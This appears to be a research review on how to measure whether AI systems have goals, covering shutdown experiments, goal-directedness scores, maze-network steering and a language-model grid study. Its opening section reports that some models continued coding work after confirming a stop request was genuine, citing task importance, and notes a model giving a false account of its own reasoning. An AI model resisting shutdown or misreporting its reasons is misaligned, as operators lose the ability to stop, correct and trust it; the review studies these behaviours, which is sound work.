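*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the argument that self-preservation helps with most goals, so agents are likely to pursue it. An agent may have several goals, and staying switched on may serve one while harming another. To predict whether it would try to stay on, we would need to know its goals and how much weight each has. A model that gives great weight to obeying its operators might predict that a shutdown will stop its work and still allow it.

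*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by inserting stop requests into recordings of coding work. The models usually complied, but none did so in every scenario. Some confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. The reasons models gave for continuing included the importance of the task, how little work was left and doubts about the request. One model was warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, but it took the warning as a reason to hurry. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish motives, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds supports this.

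Compliance is also ambiguous. In versions of the test where models could not check who had sent a request, some of the most compliant models also tended to stop when the request was text planted in a file. They may have stopped because they follow almost any instruction, rather than because they give special weight to their operators' wishes.

A more direct test of self-preservation would make shutting down the best way to complete the task. A model whose only goal is to finish the task should then shut itself down, while one that has survival as a goal should hesitate.

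### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

Dennett, who used compression as a test for real patterns, had a similar view of goals. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as though it had beliefs and desires, work out what it would rationally do, and predict that it will do that. On this view, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever the mechanism inside.

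MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They represent a goal by a utility function, which says how good each outcome is, and ask how much better it predicts a system's choices than random guessing would. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

max_β average[log P_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system actually does, and P_β(action) is the probability that the goal gives to the chosen action. This probability is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility. The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues the goal. At zero its choices are random, and when β is very large it always picks the best action. We use whichever β predicts the behaviour best, so a system that makes some mistakes can still score above zero, though it scores lower than one that always picks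 the best action. For a series of choices, we add up the scores.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is about 0.69, which makes the predicted chance of moving towards the cheese 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's action is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

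The score also measures compression. Recording each of the first mouse's moves takes one bit if we know nothing about the mouse, but only 0.72 bits if we know the goal and use an efficient code.

A mouse can score high without caring about cheese. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right, its score for the cheese is 0.69, even if it has never noticed the cheese. If we then put the cheese on either side at random and the mouse keeps going right, the score falls to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies to a particular set of conditions and can change with them. A mouse that always avoids the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative.

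The score can also favour a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to reach a target area, which the researchers widened from one square to four. The agent still behaved perfectly, but its score for the intended goal fell, because reaching a large area takes less precision and is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the one it had been given.

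MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a means can look at least as much like a goal as the end it serves. If a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. The difficulty with shutdown is similar, because when a model can finish a task only by staying switched on, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone which of the two is its goal.

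### Goals against devices

The mouse's score compares a goal with random guessing, which is a weak rival. Langosco and colleagues use a stronger one from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, who compare "agents" that pursue rewards with "devices" that just follow fixed policies. For a path τ through an environment, the two probabilities are

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

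The probability of a path under the agent hypothesis is the sum of its probabilities under each possible reward R, weighted by the prior probability η(R) of that reward. The probability under the device hypothesis is the same kind of weighted sum, taken over devices d. Under one formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system gets little of the intended reward but its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

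The negative logarithm of a path's probability under each hypothesis can be read as a description length, so a shorter length means a higher probability. In a small grid world, one policy kept going to the place where its target used to be. Its path had a length of 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, so it looked very much like an agent with the wrong goal. Another policy got stuck when its starting position changed. Its path had a length of 72 under the agent hypothesis and 69 under the device hypothesis, so it looked slightly more like a device.

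This comparison is fairer, but it depends on the prior probabilities. If the device "keep going to the top right-hand corner" has a high prior probability, we no longer need a goal to explain a policy that does this. Langosco and colleagues accept that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments.

### Whether there is anything to measure

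In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score can objectively measure a system's goals. In some of their examples, the score seems to fail. If there is no cheese in the grid, or if every move leads the mouse into the same black hole, random movement is as good as any other strategy, and the formula gives zero. They argue that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so it hardly shows that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues could agree, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence.

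A deeper objection is that any goal can be described more specifically. The mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. I think the best reply is the same as for rules, that a claim needs to specify the alternatives and the range of situations.

An experimenter can settle whether a mouse is after the cheese or the corner by moving the cheese. We don't need to settle differences between possible goals if they would never affect what the mouse does in any situation we care about.

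Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. This is a sound warning against inferring a goal from a network's internals, but researchers can test for such cases by separating the cue from the goal and seeing which one the system pursues. The choice between the yellow gem and the red line was a test of this kind.

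Their other objections are more practical. With two mice, each may need to predict what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. These problems limit where anyone can use the score, but as they say, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

They tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment seems too weak to support this, because the tasks were ordinary classification problems and many different sets of weights can produce the same function. Running the networks on a few examples would probably have shown which task each had learned.

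Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them. They also recommend observing systems in realistic simulations.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent in terms of cause and effect, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

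In one example, a mouse stands on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, choosing right works only 30 per cent of the time and choosing left works 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should then choose left, whereas a mouse with a habit of stepping towards cheese would keep choosing right.

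This test separates goals from habits much better than counting successes does. But most networks stop learning when their training ends, so they can't adapt to a change in what their actions do. By this definition, the trained CoinRun network is generally not an agent, although the network together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which would not change its behavior if the heater started to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

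The definition may fit language models more easily. Their weights are also fixed after training, but a user can tell them that an action now has a different effect. If a model responds to many such changes by adjusting its choices as a certain goal requires, it passes a version of the test.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

An experimenter can also change what a network represents without changing its environment. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

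A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from other mazes and looked at the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

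The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, tried to steer the network to each square in turn, and calculated the typical probability that it would make each correct move along the route. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways to track it. The network was also harder to redirect to squares farther from the path to the top right.

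This is strong evidence that the network's route depends on an internal marker for the cheese. It is weaker evidence about the network's goal, because the edit may have changed only where the network represents the cheese as being. Similarly, moving a town on a traveller's map changes the traveller's belief about where the town is, but not their desire to go there. Some other results fit this reading. Subtracting the activations associated with cheese made the network less likely to go to it, often as though no cheese were there, but adding them did not make it more likely.

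### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Its performance did not change significantly when the grid was rotated or reflected, or when the start and the goal were swapped, which is evidence against the model relying on simple habits such as a preference for moving right.

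The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

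The fall from 100 to 17 per cent suggests that the model fetched the key mainly because it needed the key. The remaining 17 per cent is hard to explain by the model's assigned goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the claim that the model simply pursues the goal in its instructions is a good approximation, but it omits the effect of this learned association.

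They next tested whether the model's bad moves might make sense given how it represented the grid. A probe that read the activations identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their real positions. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded grid. This could mean that the model was aiming for the goal but represented the goal's location imprecisely.

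However, that figure needs a baseline. Even an unrelated map would make some bad moves look sensible, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded one. When the researchers let the probe output several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded grids accounted for more moves, but adding candidates tends to do this whether or not the model represents them.

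The interventions also did not show that the model uses the information the probes detect. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change the moves. The moves did change when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the squares of the map, which is close to giving the model a different map, or just before the model's answer, which is close to changing the answer directly. Arghal and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

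### What would support a goal claim

Evidence that a model has a goal is stronger if the model keeps pursuing it in new conditions, particularly those in which its obvious habits would fail. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who is free to design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent behaves optimally and generalises perfectly. Arghal and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. It is more realistic to rule out specific alternative explanations one at a time. In CoinRun, researchers could test the agent on levels that require a detour to the left. If a model resists shutdown, they could give it tasks that it can complete only by shutting down.

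Editing the supposed goal should also change behaviour in ways that fit the new goal. A different next move isn't enough, since many edits could produce one. If we change the target in a grid with locked doors, the system should fetch a key when the new target is behind a door and leave the key alone when it isn't. It should also take a new route if we block the first one. The edits to the Sokoban network nearly meet this standard for routes, because the player followed the longer path that the researchers had written into the network's activations. But those edits changed how the boxes reached their targets, and nobody showed that an edit could make the network pursue a different goal.

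Finally, the goal should predict behaviour better than a list of habits of similar complexity, in situations that weren't used to choose either the goal or the habits. Mini and colleagues, for example, collected about 5,000 mazes in which their network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Predicting that it would always reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula that used only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the length of the route, which is easier to explain if the network responds to nearby cheese than if its goal is simply to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. But a few habits triggered by distance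 would predict the same choices. To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter would need mazes in which the habits lead away from both the cheese and the corner.
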